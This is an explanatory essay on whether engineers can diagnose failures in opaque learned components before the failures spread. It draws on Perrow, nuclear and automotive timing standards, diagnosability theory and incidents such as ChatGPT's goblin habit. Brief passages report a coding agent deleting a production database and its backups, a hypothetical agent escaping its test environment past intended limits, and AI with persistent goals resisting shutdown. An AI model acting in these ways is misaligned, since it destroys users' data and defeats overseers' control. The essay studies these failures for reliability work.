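# Diagnosis time for opaque learned components compared with failure propagation time

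## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

*Diagnosis time* is the time people need to find out why a system failed. *Propagation time* is the time the failure takes to spread from where it starts to the parts whose loss matters. People who study industrial accidents have compared the two since the 1980s. Some now make the same comparison for artificial intelligence, because a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from numbers fitted to data) has no written logic that an engineer can read when it goes wrong.

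In a harmless example of this problem, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins oddly often after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI began training a later model, GPT-5.5, before staff found the root cause, and GPT-5.5 did the same.

The general argument is that, for failures that matter, finding the cause will take so long that the damage happens first, even in systems whose parts affect one another only moderately fast.

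### From onset to repair

The goblin case includes all five events in the history of a failure that people eventually fix. *Onset* is when the wrong behaviour starts. *Detection* is when someone notices it. A safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits, and Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that the analysis found rises of 175 per cent for "goblin" and 52 per cent for "gremlin". *Diagnosis* is finding which fault produced the failure, well enough to choose a repair. Here the diagnosis was a personality setting named "Nerdy" and a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to raise) that favoured creature words.

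*Mitigation* stops or reduces the harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause, while *repair* removes the fault. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" setting in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered the training data. These training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added a line about goblins to the standing instructions of Codex, its coding tool.

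The reward signal was the *fault*, or defect, and the stray goblins were the *failure*, the wrong behaviour it produced. The model is a *learned component*, a system part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or reward rather than writing it directly. It is also *opaque*, because engineers can record every number inside it but cannot read those numbers as reasons or rules.

Operators often mitigate a failure before they diagnose it. They may use a *rollback*, which returns the system to an earlier version they believe works, or a *fallback*, which switches to a simpler or safer mode when they no longer trust the main component. They must act within the *recovery window*, the time between the start of the failure and the point after which nobody can prevent serious loss. In a *silent failure*, every monitor shows normal operation throughout, so detection alone can take up much of the window.

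### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory behind the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), he sorts systems by two properties. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. *Coupling* is how directly and quickly one part's failure affects others. The operators of a complex system face events that are "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", and tight coupling leaves them too little time to understand a failure before it spreads.

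Three Mile Island had both properties. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow places all four initial failures within the first thirteen seconds. One was a relief valve that stuck open while a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the coolant. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours in with the insight that saved the rest of the core. More than half the core melted. Diagnosis therefore took hours, after initial failures that took seconds, even in a plant that people had designed part by part.

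Perrow's marks of tight coupling are all ways of having no time to spare:

- No delays. The process cannot stand by until someone attends to it, as a chemical reaction cannot.
- A fixed sequence. Operators cannot reorder the steps to work around a bad one, and usually only one method reaches the goal.
- Little slack. The system has few spare supplies, machines or people to waste while someone looks for the cause.
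- Few substitutes. Buffers and replacements exist only where designers put them in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system people can often improvise them.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. A dam is simple but tightly coupled. Its failure is easy to understand but may still be impossible to stop, even with faster diagnosis.

The Ohio University reviewer adds that a system does not count as tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly "on the scale of human thinking times". The whole argument depends on this qualification, which makes coupling relative to how long people need to think. A failure that takes three days to spread leaves plenty of time for a team that can find the cause in an afternoon, but a team that needs a month has no more room than it would with a reactor. An argument about opaque components can therefore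 apply to systems that Perrow would have placed well away from the danger zone.

The argument departs from Perrow in one respect, because it concerns a single learned component that people don't understand even in isolation. Perrow's accidents arise when several failures interact, each of them trivial and easy to understand alone. The closest parallel in Perrow's book is a remark about processes that transform materials, such as chemical production, where "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". Perrow thought such systems especially prone to small failures that spread unexpectedly.

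The theory has well-known weaknesses, which also affect the argument. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow defines both properties vaguely and assigns them to whole industries. He rates commercial aircraft high on both, yet they have a remarkably low accident rate. Perrow concedes in a footnote that his ratings may partly come from a rough idea of how often each kind of system has accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues also point out that engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling (in time, control, data and structure) and usually choose how much of each to build in. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart. "Moderately coupled" therefore means little without a specified time, and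 designers may be able to loosen a system that is too tightly coupled.

Perrow also softened his view of the wider world after the year 2000 date change. Many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Correction requires diagnosis.** *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes the pattern that supports this premise: operations teams restart services, clear caches and reset states, and the system soon declines again because the root cause is still there. But "correction" can mean repair or mitigation. The premise is close to true of repair. The conclusion needs it to be true of mitigation as well, and there it is doubtful; as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High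 Reliability Organizations*, observe, a ship can carry lifeboats without a list of every way it might sink. Incidents in which operators ended the harm before they knew the cause count against the premise. Failures that came back after a restart or rollback count for it.

2. **Diagnosis of a neural network is slow.** The evidence that bears on this is dated incident records, from detection to confirmed cause, together with trials of tools that look inside networks. The network may not even be the right place to look. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes four levels at which a failure can arise: technical components, operational loops, the conduct of agents, and the surrounding network and governance. In one of its examples an AI agent under test finds a path out of its test environment, carries on past the intended limits, affects real systems and exposes weak oversight,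 so that a single incident involves all four levels.

3. **Failures in connected systems spread faster than that.** Measured times of spread would test this, provided they include the period in which nobody noticed anything.

4. **So the recovery window closes before correction arrives, even where coupling is only moderate.** Testing this takes both times from the same system, plus the time the repair itself needs. A moderately coupled system that recovered fully despite a slow diagnosis would be a counterexample.

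There is a gap between the third premise and the conclusion. A failure can finish spreading while the loss is still reversible, so propagation time is not the same as the recovery window. In the goblins case, diagnosis was slow enough that the fault reached the next model first, but nothing important was lost. The conclusion follows only if the damage is hard to undo as well as fast.

### Earlier versions

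Nobody in the earlier literature on AI accidents states the argument in quite this form, but three papers come near it.

*Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI in general. Maas, a legal scholar, argued that AI systems are opaque, often tightly coupled, and faster than the reactors Perrow studied, so errors are hard to detect and hard to stop in time. Opacity also makes it hard to identify the origin of an error, which could be a faulty sensor, biased training data, hostile input or a virus. Near misses are hard to recognise for the same reason, so operators lose their usual way of learning.

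Maas made an exception for systems whose effects pass through slow human institutions. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be biased, but courts act on its output slowly enough to give people some leeway to spot errors or test the output for statistical discrepancies. This is roughly the moderately coupled case, which Maas considered manageable. Under the newer argument, it is not manageable if diagnosis takes long enough. Maas seems to be right about this example, since a statistical check can reveal a bias without explaining it, and a court can then stop using the software.

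Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, come closest to stating the comparison itself. They list four factors that decide whether people can intervene in time:

- *time delay*, how long the AI component takes to have a significant effect, given only as an order of magnitude (seconds, hours, days);
- *observability*, from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings anyone can understand;
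- *human attention*, how often someone looks when there is no sign of trouble;
- *correctability*, from 0 to 5, which is high when operators can switch the AI off without disruption or a backup can take over quickly.

They score three systems: a robot vacuum cleaner, the chatbot Tay that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, and the fictional ship's computer HAL 9000.

| System | Time delay | Observability | Human attention | Correctability |
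|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | seconds | 3 | intermittent, weeks | 5 |
| Tay | seconds | 1 | minutes | 2 |
| HAL 9000 | milliseconds | 1 | intermittent, weeks | 0 |

The list includes the time a failure takes to spread but not the time needed to find its cause. Correctability covers only what operators can do once they have identified the problem. The score for Tay is also odd. Microsoft took the bot offline permanently with no practical downside, which should mean high correctability under the stated definition. But Williams and Yampolskiy give it a 2, perhaps because the hate speech was already public by then. If so, the low score reflects how late the response came, which a separate measure of diagnosis time would capture.

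Their grid, adapted from earlier work on organisational accidents, assigns a high risk of a system accident to medium coupling with complex interactions, the same rating as tight coupling with moderately complex interactions. They recommend a backup that uses no AI, rather than faster diagnosis, for systems that have low correctability and that operators cannot take offline.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI of their day on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, and future AI as complex and tightly coupled. "Currently, AI models are not tightly coupled," they wrote, reasoning that few systems chained models together. But they noted that many language applications already did so, and that some models learned from the output of others. Their best example is machine translation. Older systems worked in separate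 steps, with sanity checks at each step that could catch an error and stop it from spreading. A single network now does the whole job without those checks, so errors spread faster and are harder to trace.

### What has changed since 2023

Since Bianchi and colleagues submitted their essay in September 2022, developers have built many AI *agents*, systems that act through software tools over many steps and often hand work to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent produces a wrong output, the next accepts it as valid, and the consequences often broaden at each step without triggering an alarm. Three things make this worse. Agents hand over work in ordinary language, in which a wrong answer can look right in many ways. They often run on the same underlying model, so they tend to miss the same errors. They also tend to lose track of the overall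 objective, so nobody checks the result against it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "Strong Coupling" among its risks and attributes it mainly to agents that rely on other agents even when those agents do harm.

The agents are coupled because they act on each other's messages without checking them. By Perrow's criteria, this coupling is looser than it looks, because a message between two agents, unlike a chemical reaction, can usually wait for a check. Designers leave this slack unused because waiting would slow the system down. So the 2023 judgement is out of date as a description of how people deploy AI, and the objection from Leveson and colleagues, that coupling is a choice, applies more strongly to these agents than it did to reactors.

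The fastest incidents are weaker support for the argument than they appear. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software, along with all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the founder calling such failures "not only possible but inevitable", which is almost Perrow's thesis. But nine seconds is too short for anyone to diagnose a fault, even in a readable component. A badly written script with the same permissions could have done the same damage, and being able to read it would not have helped the company. Opacity makes a difference only in failures that take hours, days or weeks, when people would have found the fault in time if it had been readable.

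### Errors that nothing defends

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with persistent goals. Such a system has a reason to keep people from switching it off or retraining it, since either would interfere with its goals. An AI without persistent goals has no such reason, and many people find that reassuring because they think its operators can fix whatever it gets wrong.

There is some evidence that AI failures will often be of the second kind. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split AI models' errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes when the same model repeats the same task. A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would show mostly bias. The effect of model size on the share of variance differed between experiments, and they concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate variance. They expect AI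 to sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes a related position. It foresees people and organisations keeping control of advanced AI, and it treats accidents as a separate risk from misalignment, the pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

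The argument from slow diagnosis accepts all of this but disputes that it is reassuring. Even when nothing resists a correction, as with GPT-5.5's goblins, the correction may still arrive too late.

If Hägele and colleagues are right about variance, the effect on timing is hard to predict. An error that comes and goes between runs is difficult to reproduce, which probably slows diagnosis. It is also less likely to occur in every copy of a model at once, which would slow the failure's spread.

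## How can diagnosis time and propagation time be measured against each other?

Engineers in the nuclear, car and chemical industries have long compared the time a response needs with the time there is for it. The comparison rests on one condition. People can recover from a failure if

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < *W*

where *W* is the length of the recovery window, counted from the onset of the failure. Propagation time enters through *W*, because a failure that spreads faster usually leaves a shorter window, although the window can outlast the spread when people can undo the damage.

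Action time lasts until the action has worked. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for estimating how often operators fail, gives the example of cooling a reactor. Operators can start the cooldown quickly, but the plant may cool only at a limited rate, and the cooling usually takes much longer than working the controls. With a learned component, the slow part could be retraining the model, testing it and replacing every copy in use.

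None of the four quantities is constant. The same team may find one fault in an hour and the next in a week, and *W* depends on what else is going on. Williams and Yampolskiy retell an argument from accident research that organisations drift over the years into looser working habits, until an emergency or a special mission suddenly requires tight coordination again. *W* would then shrink just when people are least ready for it. So the useful quantity is a probability:

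chance of missing the window = P(detection time + diagnosis time + action time > *W*)

This probability puts numbers on the point that Perrow's coupling is relative to the time people need to think.

### A worked example

This hypothetical example assumes that detection and action take no time, so only diagnosis matters. It also assumes that diagnosis time is *lognormal*, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a few diagnoses take far longer than most. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, about two thirds of diagnoses take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median.

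The chance of missing the window is then

1 − Φ( ln(*W* / median) / spread )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, found in any statistics table. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *An algorithm for evaluating time-related human reliability*, apply the same formula to reactor crews. In one of their cases, a crew needs 14.2 minutes to start a backup pump and has 45. With their spread of 0.34, the crew runs out of time in roughly 0.035 per cent of attempts.

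The last column of the table adds a fallback that acts immediately without a diagnosis and works 90 per cent of the time, whether or not diagnosis is slow.

| Median diagnosis time | Recovery window | Chance of missing it | Chance with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 24 hours | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| 120 hours | 24 hours | 94.6% | 9.5% |
| 120 hours | 30 days | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The second and third rows describe the same fault and team, but the longer window reduces a near-certain loss to a small risk. With this much spread, the window has to be about 5.2 times the median diagnosis time to bring the risk down to 5 per cent, which is 26 days for the 120-hour fault.

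Without the fallback in the second row, the team would have to cut its median diagnosis time from 120 hours to about six and a half to reach 9.5 per cent.

The assumption that the fallback works independently of diagnosis time hardly matters in that row, because a fallback that fails in 10 per cent of cases caps the risk at 10 per cent. It matters much more in the first row. If the fallback fails only in cases that are slow to diagnose, the risk is 10 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. This could happen if a bad sensor feeds both the main component and its backup, and also misleads the people looking for the cause.

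The risk depends as much on the spread of diagnosis times as on their median. For the spread, the NRC offers a value of 0.28, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived from the times operators took to complete actions in reactor control rooms. With that value, the 13.6 per cent risk in the first row falls to about 1 in 23,000, while the 94.6 per cent risk in the second rises to near certainty.

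A spread of 1 may be reasonable where records are few. Dougherty and Fragola (1988), in *Foundations for a time reliability correlation system to quantify human reliability*, multiply the response time seen in simulators by a second lognormal factor for uncertainty about the model itself. If crews' own times have a spread of 0.28, the second factor needs a spread of 0.96 to bring the total to 1. Nearly all of the spread would then come from uncertainty about the model, which better records could reduce without anyone working faster.

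### Time limits in cars and chemical plants

Some faults in cars can become hazardous too quickly for a person to diagnose them. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines the *fault tolerant time interval* as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism is activated (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The blog post *FTTI* (2024) gives an example in which this interval is 500 milliseconds for unintended acceleration.

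Detection and reaction must together fit inside the interval. In a safety manual for one of its microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2024) tells designers to run the chip's self-checks often enough to detect a fault and enter a safe state in time. Diagnosis doesn't count toward the total, because the chip shuts down or limits itself and an engineer can find the cause later. The industry with the tightest windows therefore meets the condition by counting diagnosis time as zero, which is possible only where designers have identified in advance both a safe state and a check that triggers it.

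The interval is a minimum, so it is a cautious figure, but it is less exact than a number in milliseconds suggests. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticizes ISO 26262 for requiring engineers to identify and divide the interval while offering very little guidance on how. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* finds that engineers can definitively record when a fault occurs, which starts the interval, but judge subjectively when the hazard begins, which ends it.

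With a learned component, the time of the fault is also hard to define. A fault usually means an abnormal condition that arises at some moment, such as a broken wire. A network that fails to recognise pedestrians at dusk may have had that defect since training, in which case no fault arises on the road. Engineers could instead measure from the first wrong output, but they would need a way to tell that it is wrong.

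The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024 to supplement ISO 26262. The time limit still comes from the hazard to the whole vehicle, and an AI component has to fit within its share of that limit like any other part, however long it takes to understand the network.

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, use a similar measure called *process safety time*. EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. An automatic safety system should respond fast enough even under worst-case conditions. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, reports a common rule of thumb that the response should take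 less than half the process safety time, and treats the figure as a judgement about how cautious to be.

Human operators also have a time limit, which EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* measures from when an alarm sounds to when someone must act to prevent the consequences. The operator has to finish any diagnosis within that time, along with physical steps such as walking to a valve.

Process safety time, the older measure, is still under revision. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for IEC 61511, the process industries' safety standard, said that people often misuse the term. The committee was adding a new one, maximum equipment response time, because the definition of process safety time only partly helps in deciding how fast equipment must react.

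### Reactor crews and the clock

Nuclear analysts had to treat diagnosis explicitly because a reactor crew often has minutes or hours to respond and is expected to work out what is wrong. An early report for the NRC divides recovery into a diagnosis phase and an action phase, and includes realising that there is a problem in the diagnosis phase.

The best-known figures come from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Its time-reliability curve gives the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time. These are the median values for ordinary conditions:

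| Time since the first clear signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
| about 1 day | 0.00001 |

To use the curve as Kim and colleagues describe, an analyst subtracts the time for noticing the signal and the time for carrying out the action from the deadline, then looks up the remainder on the curve. This rearranges the basic condition to give the time left for diagnosis.

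The curve drops steeply and then flattens. Between 10 and 30 minutes, each extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely. After the first hour, another tenfold drop takes the rest of the day. This may be because a crew that is still wrong after an hour probably has a mistaken idea rather than too little time.

Swain and Guttmann did not measure these values in accidents. According to slides by the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes (2020), they acknowledge in the handbook that their time correlation is "wildly speculative". The correlation also assumes a trained crew using instruments that designers chose for the purpose. There is no reason to expect engineers investigating a neural network to follow the same curve, even with the minutes changed to days.

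SPAR-H, a simpler method, makes it easier to see what would have to change. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the NRC, includes its worksheets. The method assumes that, under ordinary conditions, diagnosis fails once in 100 attempts and action once in 1,000. The analyst then multiplies these rates by factors for the circumstances. For diagnosis, inadequate time makes failure certain, and barely adequate time makes it ten times more likely. More than twice the usual time, if it also exceeds 30 minutes, makes failure a hundred times less likely.

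Other factors can outweigh time. Having no procedure multiplies the risk by 50, poor displays by 10 and high complexity by 5. When three or more factors make things worse, the worksheets apply a correction that keeps the result below 1:

chance of failure = 0.01*M* / (0.01(*M* − 1) + 1)

where *M* is the product of all the factors. As an illustration, consider an engineer with no procedure for investigating an opaque component, poor indicators of what is happening inside it and a highly complex problem. With the usual amount of time, *M* is 2,500 and the chance of failure is 96 per cent. With ample time, *M* falls to 25 and the chance to 20 per cent. SPAR-H's designers had reactors in mind, so the exact percentages mean little for AI. But a long window clearly does not make up for every other disadvantage.

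### Two distributions in place of one curve

The IDHEAS method replaces the single curve with two probability distributions, one for the time required and one for the time available. The analyst estimates both and calculates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

Time available runs from when operators acknowledge a warning to when a critical quantity, such as a temperature, would cross its safety limit if nobody intervened. Any delay before the warning therefore shortens the time available. Time required covers noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. In one example, an analyst estimates that connecting a portable generator takes 30 minutes, then widens the estimate to between 25 and 40 minutes to allow for differences in staff experience.

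The NRC also gives a full calculation. The time required has a median of 20 minutes, and 95 per cent of crews finish within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the time available:

| Assumption about the time available | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
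| Lognormal | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull (a curve common in reliability work) | 2.5% |

Treating the window as fixed gives a risk about 22 times smaller than the lognormal calculation. The typical crew has ten minutes to spare in every row, so nearly all the risk comes from rare cases in which a slow crew has a short window. Comparing one average diagnosis time with one average propagation time can understate the risk of AI failures in the same way. The worked example above also has this weakness, since it holds *W* fixed.

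The basic condition also leaves out a kind of failure that the NRC counts separately. People can have plenty of time and still get the diagnosis wrong. If *P*c is the chance of failing through human error and *P*t the chance of running out of time, the overall chance of failure is

1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t)

A team that settles on the wrong cause in two days has met its deadline without fixing the fault. Misleading evidence makes this more likely. Williams and Yampolskiy recall that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island, and they expect the same risk from tools that explain an AI's behaviour. They think an AI that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation.

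The choice of when to start the clock can change the answer more than the choice of formula. Kim and colleagues describe a plant in which operators must open relief valves within 1,872 minutes of a reactor shutdown. A low-level alarm on a water tank sounds at minute 1,380, and a pilot valve opens under high pressure at minute 1,782. The operators have about 31 hours counting from the shutdown, about 8 hours from the alarm and 90 minutes from the opening of the pilot valve. Kim and colleagues propose restarting the clock when a signal comes so late that 95 per cent of crews would already have reached the step in their procedure that depends on it.

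Incidents with learned components also lack a clear starting point. The clock could start when a company releases a flawed model, when the model first gives a wrong answer, or when a user first complains. A study that starts it at the complaint can report a quick diagnosis even if most of the time available to stop the failure from spreading had already passed.

### Whether a fault can be identified in time

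All these methods estimate diagnosis time. Control theorists have studied the more basic question of whether the available signals can identify a fault at all.

*Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1995) describes a machine as a set of states, with events that move it from one state to another. Sensors record some of the events, but do not record faults directly. A fault is *diagnosable* if there is some number *n* such that, after the fault and *n* further events, only a history containing the fault could have produced the sensor record.

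To test this, engineers build a *diagnoser*, which reads the record and lists every state the real machine might be in, each marked with the faults that would have led there. If a fault can leave the diagnoser cycling forever without establishing whether the fault occurred, the fault is not diagnosable.

A diagnosis that eventually becomes certain may still come too late. *Safe Diagnosability for Fault-Tolerant Supervision of Discrete-Event Systems* (Andrea Paoli and Stéphane Lafortune, 2005) adds a list of forbidden sequences, which are chains of events that must not happen after a fault. A fault is *safely diagnosable* if the record is always enough to identify it before any forbidden sequence is complete. This is the basic condition measured in events instead of hours.

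For example, a pump might refill a tank once an hour. A valve ends each refill, and a sensor then reports the level as "normal" or "high". The valve can stick partly open, and no sensor detects this directly. The first report after it sticks is still "normal", and every later one is "high".

- If a healthy tank only ever gives "normal", the second report after the fault identifies it. The fault is diagnosable.
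- If the tank overflows during the third refill, the diagnosis comes first and the fault is safely diagnosable. A smaller tank that overflows during the second refill, before the report, has a fault that is diagnosable but not safely so.
- If the sensor can also break and report "high" from then on, the same record fits a stuck valve and a broken sensor. Waiting will never separate them, so the stuck valve is no longer diagnosable.

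The third case is easy to resolve. Sampath and co-authors let engineers group faults into types, so that engineers need to identify only the type from the record. Both faults in the example call for stopping the pump. If engineers put them in one group, the first "high" report is enough to identify the type, and they can look for the broken part afterwards. Diagnosis time therefore depends on how much people need to know to take the next action.

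The theory counts events, which may be seconds or days apart. Engineers can add clock times with a *timed failure propagation graph*, a diagram that links each fault to its visible effects and marks every link with a shortest and longest delay. A program can use this one graph and the alarms so far to work out both which faults fit the alarms and how long remains before the failure reaches a critical part.

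### The model that a neural network does not supply

Such methods need someone to write down beforehand what can go wrong and what each fault would look like. For the tank, this takes a few lines. Reactor crews rely on similar preparation, although some of their procedures start from symptoms rather than causes. Kim and colleagues assume that procedures or practice cover every task they assess, because they say nobody can count on the human response otherwise.

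Engineers can record every number a neural network computes, so nothing in it is hidden in the sense that Sampath and co-authors had in mind. But engineers have no map from those numbers to faults. Nobody can list all the faults of a trained network in advance or mark which of its internal states are healthy. Often there is also no event to detect. The reward signal behind ChatGPT's goblins affected the model during training, so the released model never passed from a healthy state to a faulty one.

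Engineers met a small version of this problem decades ago in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run a machine. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a failure called *bursting*. A controller runs smoothly for a long time, but its inputs vary too little to determine the right settings, so the settings drift with no sign of it in the machine's behaviour. Then the machine suddenly starts to swing back and forth, and the swings supply enough information for the controller to correct itself. By the time anyone investigates, the fault may have gone. Although adaptive controllers have only a handful of settings, designers could not predict bursting from the design alone, because it happened only when the controller was running the real machine.

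Part of the theory still works if engineers treat the network as a closed box and model only what surrounds it. A car could compare the network's view of the road with radar and switch to a fallback after three disagreements in a row. Its designers can check whether this rule always identifies the network as the faulty part before a collision becomes unavoidable, without knowing why the network failed. The rule fails when a wrong output looks just like a right one and no second source contradicts it. The record is then the same in both cases, so the fault is undiagnosable at that level and the failure goes undetected.

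When a diagnosis requires examining a component's internals, the time it takes must be estimated from experience. The NRC warns that even its spread of 0.28 may be too low for work outside the control room, where times vary more. A comparable figure for neural networks would have to come from dated records of past diagnoses.

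## How long does it take to find the cause when a learned component misbehaves?

Companies seldom publish when a search for a cause began and ended. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough published dates to be useful, but only one has a stated diagnosis time. In that case, it took more than a week to find a bug in the ordinary code around a model. For a fault that training put into a network's *weights* (the fitted numbers that determine its behaviour), the published dates give only a rough range of three to six months, and nobody seems to have been looking for the cause for much of that time.

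### Four steps, with and without readable code

To diagnose a learned component, engineers first try to reproduce the failure. They then work out whether the fault is in the weights, the prompt (the text the model receives), the surrounding code, the data or the hardware. If it is in the weights, they look for what in the training caused it. Finally, they change that cause and check that the behaviour changes too. Programmers debug ordinary code in much the same way, but they can read it line by line.

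A programmer who can reliably reproduce a failure can pause the program at any line and compare each value with what it should be. In deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, even reproducing the failure can be difficult. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) says this is because training starts from random numbers, so the same code can give different results on each run, and because people cannot interpret the network. It cites an investigation in which only 3 per cent of deep-learning bugs were reproducible.

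That figure must depend heavily on which bugs people count. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) cites research on speed and accuracy bugs in machine-learning frameworks with nearly the opposite result. In that research, only 3 per cent of reports were impossible to reproduce or lacked the detail needed to use them. Missing information also causes some of the difficulty. In a user trial for the 2024 paper, hints about what to edit and which components mattered cut the time to reproduce a bug by 24 per cent.

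A trained network is in some ways easier to experiment on than most systems. Its weights are a file, so engineers can copy it exactly and run thousands of copies on the same input. They can delete one sentence from the prompt, or switch off part of the network, and compare the results. But they still need the original input, which may include a long conversation, the outputs of many software tools and the state of a website on a particular day.

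The next step is to find the faulty part, and there is no single place to start. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into six layers, from the service users see, through the model and the software that runs it, down to the hardware, and describes faults in every layer.

Some existing tools take a bug report and rank a project's source files by how likely they are to contain the fault. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) compares 2,365 deep-learning bugs with 2,913 bugs from other software, and reports that such tools perform poorly on the deep-learning bugs. A likely reason is that the causes often involve something other than source code, such as training data, graphics processors or outside libraries. Engineers can still narrow the search by swapping one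 layer at a time, for instance by running the same model with last month's prompt.

When the fault is in the weights, engineers also lack the history of changes that ordinary software has. If a program worked last month and fails today, a programmer can test the version halfway between and keep halving the range, which finds the faulty change among 1,000 in about ten tests. Training doesn't produce a list of separate changes, because each example or reward shifts many weights slightly and the effects mix. Engineers can save copies of the weights during training to find out when a behaviour first appeared, but this doesn't identify the cause. Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2022) add in *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects* that a wrong prediction is sometimes the only symptom. If someone repairs the fault by retraining, the code may not change, so its history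 won't show the next team what worked.

Confirming a suspected cause takes the longest. In ordinary software, a programmer can change the suspect line and run the program again, often within minutes. Engineers who suspect something in a network's training have to retrain at least part of the network and then measure how often the behaviour still occurs, because they can't tell from the new weights whether the fault has gone. Changing the input and watching the output is much faster, but it only shows what triggers the behaviour, not how the network acquired it.

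### Several learned components in a chain

Even before large language models, engineers had trouble tracing errors to one component in a chain. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed the objects and actions it detected. A second turned the list into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph, and a third chose the caption that fitted the photograph best.

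One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the second component had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the third had picked that sentence anyway. All three contributed to the error, and the designers could not say how much of it came from each.

Repairing one component could even make the result worse. In another photograph, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When the list was corrected, the second component had to describe a teddy bear wearing glasses. This was improbable given its training, so it produced a caption about a person instead.

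Nushi and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating repairs. They paid online workers to correct one component's output, passed the corrected output to the rest of the system, and had workers rate the new captions. Before any correction, 57.8 per cent of captions for 1,000 images were satisfactory. Correcting the detector improved the system by 18 per cent, correcting the sentence writer by 3 per cent, and correcting the final chooser by 27 per cent. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the chooser.

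The method requires components that pass each other something people can read and correct, such as a list of words or, for AI agents, messages in ordinary language. It doesn't work on a single network that does the whole job, because engineers cannot correct the network's intermediate results by hand.

### The goblins, from November to April

The goblins in ChatGPT are the best-documented public case of engineers tracing a fault in a model's behaviour back to its training. OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026, and the events ran as follows:

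- **November 2025.** After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its verbal habits and measured the 175 per cent rise in "goblin". The level did not look especially alarming to them.
- **By mid-March 2026.** With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger rise. A second analysis gave the first link to the "Nerdy" personality setting, which OpenAI retired in the middle of the month.
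- **Date not published.** OpenAI traced the habit to the reward, with GPT-5.5 already in training.
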